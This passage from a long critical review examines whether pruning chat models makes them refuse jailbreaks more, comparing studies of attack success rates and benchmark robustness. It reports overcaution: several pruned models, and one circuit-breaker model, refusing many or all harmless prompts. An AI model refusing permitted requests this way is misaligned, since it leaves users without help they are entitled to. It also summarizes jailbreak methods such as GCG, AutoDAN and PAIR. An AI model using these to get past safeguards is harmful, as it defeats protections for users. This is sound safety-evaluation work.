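Hasan and colleagues also made four comparisons with the dense model, which increased the probability of getting a low p-value by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by four, giving about 0.35. A paired test is arguably more suitable because both models faced the same ten requests, and an exact paired test gives 0.125 before any correction. None of these figures rules out a real effect, because ten requests are too few. A study would need about 80 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 20%.

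The results also vary oddly with sparsity. GCG succeeded four times at 20% sparsity, never at 30%, and four times at 40%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the safety benefit peaks at a higher sparsity under GCG because GCG is a more efficient attack and so requires stronger regularization. But this explanation rests on one low count among five, and a second run might not reproduce the zero because GCG picks its candidate tokens partly at random.

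An early version of the paper recommended 10–20% sparsity, and the workshop version extends the range to 30%. Of the tests on Llama-2 Chat, only GCG supports the higher limit. On the study's own tasks and on AdvBench, the model at 30% sparsity refused fewer prompts than the unpruned model.

The AdvBench results are also too close to tell the models apart. Llama-2 Chat refused 99.6% of these prompts before pruning, so it had almost no room to improve. Non-refusals fell from 21 to 14 at 20% sparsity, a difference that could be due to chance (the exact p-value is about 0.3). That p-value assumes the prompts are independent, but AdvBench contains many near-duplicates.

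### Refusals of harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all these tests. To show that pruning made a model better at recognizing harm, Hasan and colleagues would also have needed to measure how often it refused harmless requests. Their capability benchmarks suggest that the pruned models still answered ordinary questions, but over-refusal usually affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

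Putting 225 harmless tasks into the same ten templates would have been a good control, because it would show whether the pruned model had become more sensitive to harm or just more likely to refuse unusual prompts. The results without a template could also reflect over-refusal. The dense Llama-2 Chat complied with 44% of the plainly stated misinformation tasks, so some of the tasks may be borderline enough that refusing more of them is not clearly an improvement.

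*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) included this control, and one of its models was the same Mistral Instruct v0.2 on which Wanda had no effect. Its method calculates each weight's Wanda score separately on the model's unsafe and safe responses, then divides the first score by the second. A high ratio means the weight matters more to unsafe responses. The method repeatedly picks the layer component where such weights are most concentrated and deletes 10% of that component's weights, until it has removed at least 3% of the model.

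The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to HarmBench requests and the percentage of harmless JailbreakBench prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Unsafe, dense | Unsafe, pruned | Harmless refused, dense | Harmless refused, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 (7B) | 22.8 | 1.2 | 22.7 | 46.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 | 3.8 | 16.3 | 24.3 |

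Pruning nearly eliminated the 7B model's unsafe answers but doubled its refusals of harmless prompts. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would not have detected that increase. GCG's success rate on the 7B model fell from 53.2% to 17.5%, and the success rates of three other automated attacks fell from around 50% to between 1% and 22%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose less in the larger models, by about 8 points each.

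Si and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7B model with a defence called circuit breaking. The fine-tuned model produced no unsafe answers but refused every harmless prompt.

Their pruning removed roughly 3% of Mistral's weights, close to the roughly 4% removed in Hasan and colleagues' 20% setting. Deleting a few weights can evidently change Mistral's refusals, so which weights are removed matters much more than how many. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that when the refusal mechanism of a pruned Mistral-Instruct model was also disabled, the reduction in harmful answers did not persist, whereas in Llama-Instruct it did. This kind of pruning therefore seems to work in Mistral mostly by making the model refuse more, which fits the rise in refusals of harmless requests.

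*What Breaks and What Comes Back* also considers refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts together. Its unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After layer removal and one form of retraining, those rates fell to 50% and 6%. Comparing only the rates for unsafe prompts would make the original model look far safer, but would miss the drop in refusals of harmless ones.

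### Other missing controls

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication or a critique of the study by Hasan and colleagues. The best evidence on its other missing controls comes from research on related questions.

A basic control would be to damage the model by the same amount in another way, such as deleting weights at random or making small random changes to them. If either raised refusals as much, the benefit would not come from Wanda or sparsity. The closest test is by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight of Llama-2 7B Chat by its importance for refusing harmful requests, using Wanda and a second, gradient-based method, and deleted the lowest-scoring weights. As a baseline, they deleted weights at random.

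Deleting weights at random made the model noticeably less safe, and deleting 10% of them this way cut its average accuracy on six standard tasks from 58% to below 50%. Deleting the weights least important for safety kept accuracy above 50% and slightly improved resistance to two attacks. One used adversarial suffixes, and the other changed how the model selects output tokens and allowed five attempts.

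This partly supports Hasan and colleagues, since it comes from the same model and a related method. It also suggests that indiscriminate damage does not raise refusals. The suffix result is weaker evidence because Wei and colleagues computed their suffixes in advance. They note that suffixes found on the original model may not transfer to a modified one, so an attacker who searched again might do better. The second attack doesn't have this problem. However, Wei and colleagues judged success by the absence of refusal phrases and did not report over-refusal either.

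Random deletion is an imperfect control because it removes some weights that Wanda would keep, so it does more damage at the same sparsity. A better control would be random noise just strong enough to reduce the model's ability to predict ordinary text by as much as Wanda does.

Two studies of weight noise give little reason to expect that random changes to a model's weights would raise refusals. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), small random changes left aligned models as safe as before, but changes beyond a certain size abruptly destroyed their safety. The researchers call the safe region a "safety basin". The aligned models may have had little room to improve, since they already resisted attacks much better than models without safety training. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), weight noise consistently made attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct more successful. So if the gain at 20%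 sparsity is real, it probably depends on which weights Wanda removes.

The studies also lack repeated pruning runs. Wanda's scores depend on a small sample of text, so a different sample would give a somewhat different mask. Llama-2 Chat's average refusal rate changed by only a few points between 10% and 20% sparsity, and without several masks at each level there is no way to tell how much of this change is noise. A model's answers can also vary when it selects tokens at random. Si and colleagues sampled each answer three times and reported confidence intervals of 18.0% to 27.8% unsafe answers for the dense 7B Mistral model and 0.3% to 2.3% for the pruned one. These intervals cover variation in the test results but not in which weights were pruned.

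Hasan and colleagues called for tests of larger models and other compression methods. Results for other methods are mixed. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removing whole layers lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts in every model family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. When Si and colleagues deleted 3% of Mistral's weights evenly in a single pass, its unsafe answers fell by half, but its score for the quality of ordinary conversation fell from 8.1 to 2.7 out of 10. A model can therefore give fewer unsafe answers because pruning has broken it.

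The three chat models in the original study all date from 2023, and developers have since changed both their models and their safety training. The studies of newer models described here used targeted deletion, layer removal or noise. None repeated the original method of applying Wanda only to the attention layers, so the evidence for that method's reported benefit still comes only from Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna.

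## Do other tests of compressed language models agree?

Few other tests of compressed language models resemble those of Hasan and colleagues. Studies of pruning done only to save memory and computation find that pruned models are less robust to altered text, but these studies did not test jailbreaks. In the studies that did test jailbreaks, researchers chose which weights to delete with safety in mind.

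### Altered text is not a jailbreak

Most compression benchmarks measure robustness mainly as accuracy on altered text. An attacker takes a sentence that a model classifies correctly and misspells a word or swaps in a near-synonym, so that a person still reads it the same way but the model gets it wrong. AdvGLUE is a standard collection of such examples, covering tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

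This is the closest text equivalent of an adversarial image, since a small change to an input with a correct label causes an error. A jailbreak, by contrast, succeeds when the model answers a request instead of refusing it, and the model usually interprets the request well enough to answer. Pruning could therefore make a model less accurate on altered text and still make it refuse more jailbreaks.

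Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *LLMCBench*, compared three pruning methods at 50% sparsity with four methods of quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. They combined accuracy on AdvGLUE with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Leaving out the averaging over models, their trust score is

$$100\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{A'_{\text{rob}}}{A_{\text{rob}}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{A'_{\text{tru}}}{A_{\text{tru}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

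where $A$ is the dense model's accuracy on each test and $A'$ is the compressed model's. The dense model scores 100 by definition. All the quantization methods scored above 95 and all the pruning methods below it. Wanda and SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, scored below 90 with unstructured pruning.

This score can't show how much of the loss was in robustness. A model scores 90.6 if it keeps 80% of its accuracy on altered text and all of its truthfulness, or the reverse. The ranking is also odd, because LLM-Pruner, which removes whole structures, had the best trust score of the pruning methods (94.1) but the worst score for ordinary ability (68.6, against 86.8 for Wanda at 50% unstructured sparsity). Yang and colleagues conclude that preserving ability does not guarantee trustworthiness. Alternatively, the dense models may already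 have been almost guessing on the altered text, in which case a badly damaged model that also guessed would lose very little accuracy.

### The August 2026 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues reported robustness separately. They pruned three instruction-tuned models with Wanda and SparseGPT, using unstructured, 4:8 and 2:4 sparsity. Their robustness score averages results on AdvGLUE, on instructions with added noise, and on inputs unlike the training data. The table gives the Wanda scores in percent.

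| Model | Dense | Unstructured | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 68.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 56.5 |

All 18 pruned models, including the SparseGPT versions, scored about 4 to 24 points lower than their dense originals. Quantizing Qwen2.5 7B to four bits raised its score by 0.6 or 1.0 points, depending on the method. Results were less predictable for smaller models, and one of the two methods lowered the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2's score by about 8 points.

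The two N:M patterns show that the damage depends on more than the fraction of weights removed. Both remove half the weights, but 2:4 gives the pruning method less choice. In each group of eight neighbouring weights, 4:8 can keep any four (70 combinations), while 2:4 must keep two from each half (36 combinations). In four of six comparisons, the 2:4 model was less robust than the 4:8 model, by 3 to 10 points. In the other two, it was more robust, by 0.1 and 1.9 points.

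The benchmark's overall score hides much of this because it averages robustness with ethics, privacy and fairness. With Wanda's 2:4 pattern, Llama lost 24 points of robustness and 22 of ethics, but its fairness score doubled from 36% to 72%, so its overall score fell by only about 4 points. Because the model had become worse at most other things, the large fairness gain probably has more to do with the fairness test than with the model.

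Lin and colleagues advise against using pruned models where trustworthiness matters. Their results support this advice for altered text but provide little evidence about jailbreaks. They took their tests from a larger benchmark, TrustLLM, but left out its safety category, which covers harmful outputs.

They also calculated the pruning scores on Wikipedia text. Wanda scores a weight partly by the size of its typical input, and encyclopedia articles contain no requests for a model to refuse. The scores therefore didn't directly measure which weights matter for refusal. Wanda could still have preserved those weights if they also help with ordinary text.

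### Low-rank models and a misleading measure of robustness

*Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong and colleagues (2024), examined how quantization and pruning affect the trustworthiness of language models. *Decomposed Trust*, by Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), extended this work to low-rank factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and two factors of rank 1,024 have half as many. The factorization keeps only the directions with the largest singular values. The entries of the factors can all be nonzero, so a low-rank model isn't sparse in the usual sense.

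They reported that this generally made models more robust. They measured robustness by the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, between ordinary text and altered text from AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE. The table shows their results for plain singular value decomposition (SVD), one of three methods they tested. The percentages in the first column are the share of the total singular values that each model kept.

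| Model | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, dense | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| SVD, 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| SVD, 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| SVD, 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, dense | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| SVD, 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| SVD, 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Across all three methods, the compressed LLaMA models had a smaller drop in accuracy than the dense model in 19 of 27 comparisons. But a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a model is more robust. A model that correctly answers 90% of ordinary questions and 60% of altered ones drops 30 points, while one that guesses at random between two answers has a drop of about zero but gets only about 50% of the altered questions right. The tables omit the accuracies, so readers can't tell whether a small drop reflects robustness or poor performance on the ordinary questions.

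Several results suggest that the compressed models were closer to random guessing. The dense Qwen model could drop 63 points on duplicate questions only because it got at least 63% of the ordinary ones right. After compression, altering the text made almost no difference to its accuracy. Three of the compressed LLaMA models each did slightly better on altered text than on ordinary text in one task, which is what random variation around a constant accuracy would produce. When asked whether an action was wrong, with no worked examples in the prompt, the LLaMA model that kept 50% of its singular values scored 12.8%, far below the dense model's 52.9%. The same compressed model reached 56.7% when the prompt included examples, so it was not completely broken.

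Asante and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that discarding small singular values improves robustness, because it lowers the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Feng and colleagues used the same quantity to argue that heavy pruning makes networks fragile. The arguments conflict because only one includes zero singular values in the ratio. Removing the smaller value from diag(1, 0.01) gives diag(1, 0). The condition number falls from 100 to 1 if the zero is ignored, but becomes infinite if it is included. The layer can amplify a perturbation by a factor of at most 1 both before and after the removal, so the theory does not establish a gain in robustness.

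The study tested jailbreak instructions, such as telling the model that it was an immoral assistant, only on uncompressed models. It also measured whether a model would call an immoral act acceptable rather than whether it would help with a harmful request.

The nearest test of safety in the compressed models was about privacy. The researchers gave a model personal details, such as a phone number, and then asked for them back. Without worked examples, the dense LLaMA-2 13B leaked the details 5.7% of the time, and its compressed versions between 26% and 57%. Asante and colleagues suggest that compression discards part of the internal signal that triggers a refusal. If $\lambda_k$ is the strength of this signal along the $k$-th singular direction and the model keeps $r'$ of $r$ directions, the squared size of the missing part is

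$$\sum_{k=r'+1}^{r} \lambda_k^2$$

This could happen in a chat model whose refusal signal depends on the weaker directions. But it can't explain most of the increase here, because the compressed model was the base version of LLaMA-2, which lacks the chat version's safety training. The dense model refused only 2.4% of these requests, so losing every refusal could have raised leakage by at most 2.4 points.

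### A warning without pruned models

In *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (July 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues review the risks of running language models on local devices and argue that pruning makes the models easier to jailbreak. They say pruning methods treat the weights behind refusal as unimportant because safety is a small part of what a model learns, so a pruned model can still write fluently after losing some of its safeguards.

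Their experiments do not test this. They compared six small models at full precision and after 4-bit quantization, and pruned none of them. The safety test had only ten harmful prompts. After quantization, two models refused one more prompt, one refused one fewer, and three refused the same number. One of those three, Llama 3.2, was a 4-bit version in both sets of results.

The works Huang and colleagues cite do not establish the claim either. They cite Wei and colleagues for the idea that pruning breaks up the weights behind safety, but Wei and colleagues damaged safety by deliberately targeting it, which compression methods do not do. Another source is about the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, and not about the model's weights. They cite Hasan and colleagues for the claim that pruning disrupts internal representations of safety, but Hasan and colleagues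 found that light pruning increased refusals.

The warning may still be right for some kinds of pruning. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* provides better evidence for it, since removing whole layers reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family tested. The review also sensibly advises including safety in the criterion for deleting weights. Researchers who have tried this have found large effects from small deletions.

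### Deleting the weights least relevant to safety

Refusal relies on a small share of a model's weights, so the effect of pruning depends heavily on whether it removes them. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights least relevant to safety from Llama-2 7B Chat slightly improved its resistance to attack, while deleting weights at random made the model less safe.

They found something similar with low-rank compression. They kept the directions that contributed most to the model's refusals, rather than those with the largest singular values. As they removed more of the other directions, an attack that manipulates how the model selects its output tokens succeeded less often. The success rate of adversarial suffixes, which were again computed on the original model, rose and fell erratically. Low-rank compression can therefore leave refusal intact, at least against one attack, if the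 method takes refusal into account.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the deleted weights may have made the model less safe. But without a test of harmless requests, we can't rule out that the model simply refused more requests of every kind.

They observed that the weights that matter for safety overlap more with those that matter for general ability in attention layers than in MLP layers, which may help explain the results of Hasan and colleagues. A general-purpose score such as Wanda's is meant to protect general ability, so in attention layers it may also protect much of what the model needs to refuse. This would explain how light pruning could leave refusal unharmed, but not why refusals increased.

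### Deleting weights that favour unsafe answers

Si and colleagues looked for weights that contribute more to unsafe answers than to safe ones. They asked the model many harmful questions, used a separate classifier to label its answers safe or unsafe, and picked 32 varied examples of each kind. They then scored the weights on the answers alone, because that is where the unsafe behaviour appears.

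They tested three ways of removing about 3% of Mistral 7B's weights. One-pass pruning spread the deletions evenly across the model. Greedy pruning took one component at a time and recalculated the scores after each deletion. Beam search did the same but kept five partly pruned models at each step, so that one poor early choice did not determine the result. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe, the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation.

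| Version of Mistral 7B | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| One-pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Greedy | 1.7 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.2 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

All three pruned models had about the same sparsity, so the differences in their results came from where each method pruned. One-pass pruning ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation and left nearly ten times as many unsafe answers as beam search.

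The pruned model predicted the text of harmful requests about as well as the dense model did, so pruning did not seem to impair its comprehension of them. But it began its answers differently, giving a lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer and a higher one to refusal phrases. On the harmful test prompts, its refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

Refusals rose by 37.5 points, more than the 21.6-point fall in unsafe answers. If no response counted as both unsafe and a refusal, about 21% of the dense model's responses were neither, compared with about 6% after pruning. So pruning also replaced many acceptable answers with refusals, which matches the doubling of refusals for harmless prompts.

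Resistance improved more against some attacks than others. The success rate of AutoDAN, which automatically evolves handwritten jailbreak templates, fell from 45.7% to 0.7%. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, fell only from 54.0% to 21.8%. AutoDAN is closer than PAIR to Hasan and colleagues' templates, so a result on templates may overstate how well a pruned model would resist an attacker who keeps rephrasing.

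The method also worked on two variants of the model. In a version quantized to eight bits, unsafe answers fell from 20.7% to 3.8%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21% to 41%. Si and colleagues also pruned LLaVA, which combines a Mistral language model with an image encoder, but only its language part. Unsafe answers fell from 17.1% to 2.0%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 17.0% to 26.3%.

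A long prompt telling the dense Mistral 7B to put safety first eliminated its unsafe answers with no pruning or other change to its weights, but the model then refused 59.7% of harmless prompts. Pruning led to fewer of these refusals and added no text for the model to process.

### Making safety less concentrated

If refusal depends on few weights, another approach is to spread it across more of them. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026) used temporary pruning during training to do this. They gradually switched off the neurons on which a model's safety most depended and trained the rest of the model to refuse without them. By the end of training, all the neurons they had first identified were off, so any remaining safety had to come from other parts of the network.

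The training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same request. For a harmful request $x$, the preferred answer $y_c$ might be a refusal and the rejected answer $y_r$ a harmful reply. The training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, and the harmful answer less likely.

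Switching off all the neurons at once would have left the model with little safety to build on and weakened its other abilities. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that their tests confirmed the advantage of the gradual approach, which also let them train on a small set of examples.

The tests covered four models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The trained models were much harder to jailbreak by tampering with their weights, even when the attacker deleted three times as many neurons as in the undefended model. They also resisted a range of ordinary jailbreak prompts better, although the training included no examples of them. Attack success rates fell by up to 90%. The models became more truthful and largely kept their general abilities.

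The 90% reduction is the largest, so typical gains were smaller. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training on refusals rather than from spreading safety more widely. A comparison with the same training but no neurons switched off separates the two explanations. In experiments by Si and colleagues, ordinary DPO lowered Mistral's unsafe answers only modestly, from 22.8% to 17.0%, but they used a different model and training data.

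The result is weak evidence that sparsity improves robustness, because the pruning was temporary and was meant to make safety depend on more of the network. Spreading safety across more weights seems to have helped. Ordinary pruning doesn't do this by itself, because it removes weights without training the others to replace their function.

### Amount or choice?

Which weights are deleted explains these results better than how many. Deleting about 3% of Mistral's weights produced anything from a model that could barely hold a conversation to one that conversed fairly well and almost never gave an unsafe answer. In Llama-2 Chat, safety-guided deletion made the model safer, while random deletion made it less safe. If sparsity itself protected models, random deletion should have helped too.

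The amount of pruning still matters because it limits how selective a method can be. A method can delete 3% of the weights by removing only those it scores as least useful or most harmful, but deleting half means removing many that the model needs. At that level, every pruning method tested in the benchmarks led to losses.

The 20% setting of Hasan and colleagues removed about 7% of the weights in Llama-2's blocks, which is much closer to the selective end of this range, so the benchmark results at 50% don't contradict their finding. The safety-guided studies don't confirm it either, because Hasan and colleagues pruned with Wanda, which doesn't choose weights for their effect on safety. A direct test would prune the same chat model to the same light sparsity with several pruning scores, then measure both jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests.

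## Is pruning a regularizer that helps against unseen attacks?

A network can fit its training data partly by memorizing quirks of that data, such as a mislabelled photograph or a phrase that happens to appear in most refusals. Regularization reduces this kind of fit. Hasan and colleagues propose that pruning with Wanda regularizes a chat model, so its refusals generalize better to inputs unlike its training data, including jailbreak templates. If they are right, the unpruned model's failures come partly from memorized quirks, and pruning removes these while preserving the model's general tendency to refuse.

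"Generalizing better" can mean handling new examples of a familiar kind, inputs that have changed by chance, or inputs an attacker has chosen. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

### Extra training or fewer weights?

*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) tested the old idea that pruned image classifiers generalize better because they have fewer weights to memorize with. Its pruning method repeatedly deletes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrains the network for nearly the whole original schedule. A heavily pruned network therefore gets many times more training than the dense original.

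To separate the two effects, they trained dense networks on the same long schedule without pruning, and narrower networks on the normal schedule. They also gave some training images random wrong labels, so they knew which examples a network should not fit. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that VGG16 misclassified.

| Wrong training labels | Dense | Dense, longer training | Pruned | Narrower |
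|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 28.2 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| 60% | 62.7 | 59.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 |

Longer training alone explains all of the benefit of pruning when the labels are correct. When many labels are wrong, having fewer weights matters far more, and a narrower network gets most of the same benefit.

The training losses show why. The dense VGG16, trained with 15% wrong labels, memorized them. Its average loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06, which corresponds to giving the wrong label a typical probability of about 94%. The pruned network's loss on those images was 3.28, or a probability of about 4%. On correctly labelled images, the typical probability given to the label fell much less, from about 97% in the dense network to 73% in the pruned one.

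Pruning helped little where the dense network had not memorized the wrong labels. On ImageNet with 15% wrong labels, the dense 50-layer residual network had a loss of 7.5 on the mislabelled images, worse than guessing evenly among the 1,000 classes. Pruning lowered its test error only from 26.4% to about 26.1%, and longer training without pruning did slightly better. The argument that pruning regularizes chat models therefore depends on how much they have memorized from their safety training, which Hasan and colleagues did not measure.

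They cite this work as evidence that pruning limits the harm from noisy samples. But the noise was in the training labels and the test images were ordinary, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about unusual inputs.

The pruning was also very different. Wanda involves no retraining, so longer training can't explain its effect. Pruning had a regularizing effect only at high sparsity. In a 20-layer residual network with correct labels, pruning lowered the training loss even with 74% of the weights removed, and raised it on nearly all groups of images only at about 91% sparsity and above. Hasan's 20% setting removed about 7% of the weights in Llama-2's blocks.

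### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, measured it in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They trained the network for 200 epochs on images attacked with ten steps of PGD and tested it on images attacked with twenty. FlyingBird+, their extension of FlyingBird, deletes more weights when the gap between training and held-out images grows, and restores more when progress stalls. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, at the best point in training and at the end. The last column gives the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, in percentage points.

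| Network | Best | Final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| FlyingBird+, 80% sparsity | 51.7 | 47.5 | 23.9 |
| FlyingBird+, 90% sparsity | 50.9 | 49.3 | 15.2 |
| Random mask, 90% sparsity | 47.1 | 45.0 | 15.1 |
| Small dense network, as many weights as at 90% | 46.8 | 45.5 | 13.9 |

The dense network lost 7.5 points after its peak, while FlyingBird+ at 90% sparsity lost 1.6. This is good evidence that sparsity can regularize adversarial training.

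The practical gain is smaller, because a developer can get nearly all of the benefit without pruning by keeping the dense network from its best epoch. Chen and colleagues chose that epoch with a separate validation set, and the dense network then reached 51.1%, within 0.6 points of both FlyingBird+ networks. The same holds for their other datasets. On CIFAR-100, FlyingBird+ at 80% sparsity finished training 3.8 points above the dense network, but its best result was 0.3 points below the dense network's best.

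A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement. The small dense network had both the narrowest gap in the table and the lowest peak, because it also fitted the attacked training images poorly. Sparsity did not always reduce overfitting. A second method, Robust Bird, fixes its mask after a few epochs of ordinary training. It slightly increased the drop after the peak for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, from 5.6 to 6.0 points.

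These networks were also tested on PGD, the attack they had trained on, so the narrower gap shows better generalization to new images, not to new kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues report that sparsity also narrowed the gap under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack had the same perturbation budget and includes two versions of PGD. A jailbreak template unlike anything in a model's safety training is a bigger change from training.

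### Noise, blur and unfamiliar domains

Corrupted images are a better example of unusual inputs. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, used CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. They tried six pruning methods on networks of several sizes, at sparsities from 50% to 95%.

Whether pruning helped on corrupted images depended on the method. Pruning a trained network once and then fine-tuning it made it worse on these images, particularly at high sparsity, and so did pruning gradually during training. Two methods that retrain almost from the start after every round of pruning gave moderate improvements. The largest gains came from two methods that never train the weights and only search for which random weights to keep, though their accuracy on clean images sometimes fell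 slightly.

Extra training may explain the moderate gains. Pruning 20% of the remaining weights per round takes 14 rounds to reach 95% sparsity, so the pruned networks received roughly 14 times as much training as the dense ones. Extra training can't explain the gains from searching for a mask over untrained weights. Diffenderfer and colleagues also added waves of a single frequency to the images, and these mask-only networks made fewer errors at nearly every frequency, in some cases by 50 percentage points. So sparse networks can handle corruption better, but the usual recipe of pruning and fine-tuning does not produce networks that do.

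None of this involves an attacker, and the difference is large. Take the single neuron from the example of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 8/255 to each input. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically shift the output by

$$0.1 \times \frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.17$$

whereas an attacker who picks the direction of every change shifts it by 9.6. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.3. Random noise then flips the answer about 4% of the time. If regularization halves the neuron's sensitivity without reducing the lead, noise flips the answer only about 0.03% of the time, an enormous improvement on a corruption benchmark. The attacker still shifts the output by 4.8 and succeeds every time.

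Hasan's ten jailbreak templates are fixed, so they are more like a corruption benchmark than like PGD. A model that refuses more of them may be no harder to break for an attacker who keeps rewriting the prompt.

The August 2026 study by Sazdar and colleagues tested networks on kinds of image not seen in training. Average accuracy across five image collections was 65.7% for the dense networks, 65.9% at both 20% and 40% sparsity, and 62.2% at 80%. The average at 40% sparsity includes a rise from 85.7% to 87.8% on PACS and a fall from 54.2% to 51.1% on photographs from wildlife cameras.

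They attribute the gains to deleting weights on which the training domains disagree. But when they learned a mask without the disagreement score, results at low sparsity were almost the same, so the gains may have come from training the mask. Magnitude pruning, which like Wanda needs no training, did not help. At 40% sparsity, it changed accuracy on unseen domains by −0.1 points on PACS and −0.7 on OfficeHome.

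On OfficeHome, the 80%-sparse network was 5 points less accurate on clean images from unseen domains, but 11 points more accurate on the same domains under PGD at a budget of 1/255. So if the robustness gain is real, better generalization can't be its cause.

### Do higher perplexities show regularization?

Hasan and colleagues offer two analyses of their own. The first uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

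$$\mathrm{PP} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

They computed the perplexity of each harmful task alone and inside the jailbreak templates, averaging over the ten templates. When a task alone had about the same perplexity under the dense Llama-2 Chat and the 20%-sparse version, the templated prompt had higher perplexity under the sparse version. They conclude that pruning with Wanda acts as a regularizer because it makes the model more sensitive to artificial text without raising perplexity on ordinary text.

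Pruning slightly worsened the model's predictions. On WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 6.94 for the dense model to 7.02, 7.16 and 7.26 at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. At 20%, scores also fell on five of seven ability benchmarks, though by at most 1.5 points. A regularizer in the usual sense should improve predictions on new text, or at least not worsen them. These figures show no gain, although some of the rise in perplexity could be lost memorization, since Llama-2 probably saw much of Wikipedia in training.

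Damage from pruning would produce the same pattern in the templates. Jin and colleagues discuss earlier findings that compression hurts image classifiers most on rare kinds of images, and jailbreak templates are a rare kind of text. A comparison with harmless but equally unusual prompts, such as role-playing games or instructions in an invented format, would show whether the sparse model reacts to jailbreaks in particular or just predicts all unusual text less well.

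It is also unclear why a surprising prompt should lead to a refusal. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the prompt, and the model has no mechanism for refusing text because it is improbable. The pruned Mistral of Si and colleagues refused far more harmful requests, even though the perplexity of those requests did not rise. Hasan's comparison stops at 20% sparsity. If template perplexity kept rising at 30%, as WikiText perplexity did, while refusals fell, sensitivity to unusual text could not be the main cause of refusal.

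### Pruning a linear regression

The second analysis applies Wanda to ordinary least squares, which fits a weighted sum of input features to a target. Each simulated feature is a shared random value plus a small variation of its own, so the features are strongly correlated. The target is a fixed weighted sum of the features plus noise. Hasan and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 points, deleted the 30% with the lowest Wanda scores, and compared errors on fresh data over 60 trials. They did this for twelve combinations of feature count, variation size and noise level.

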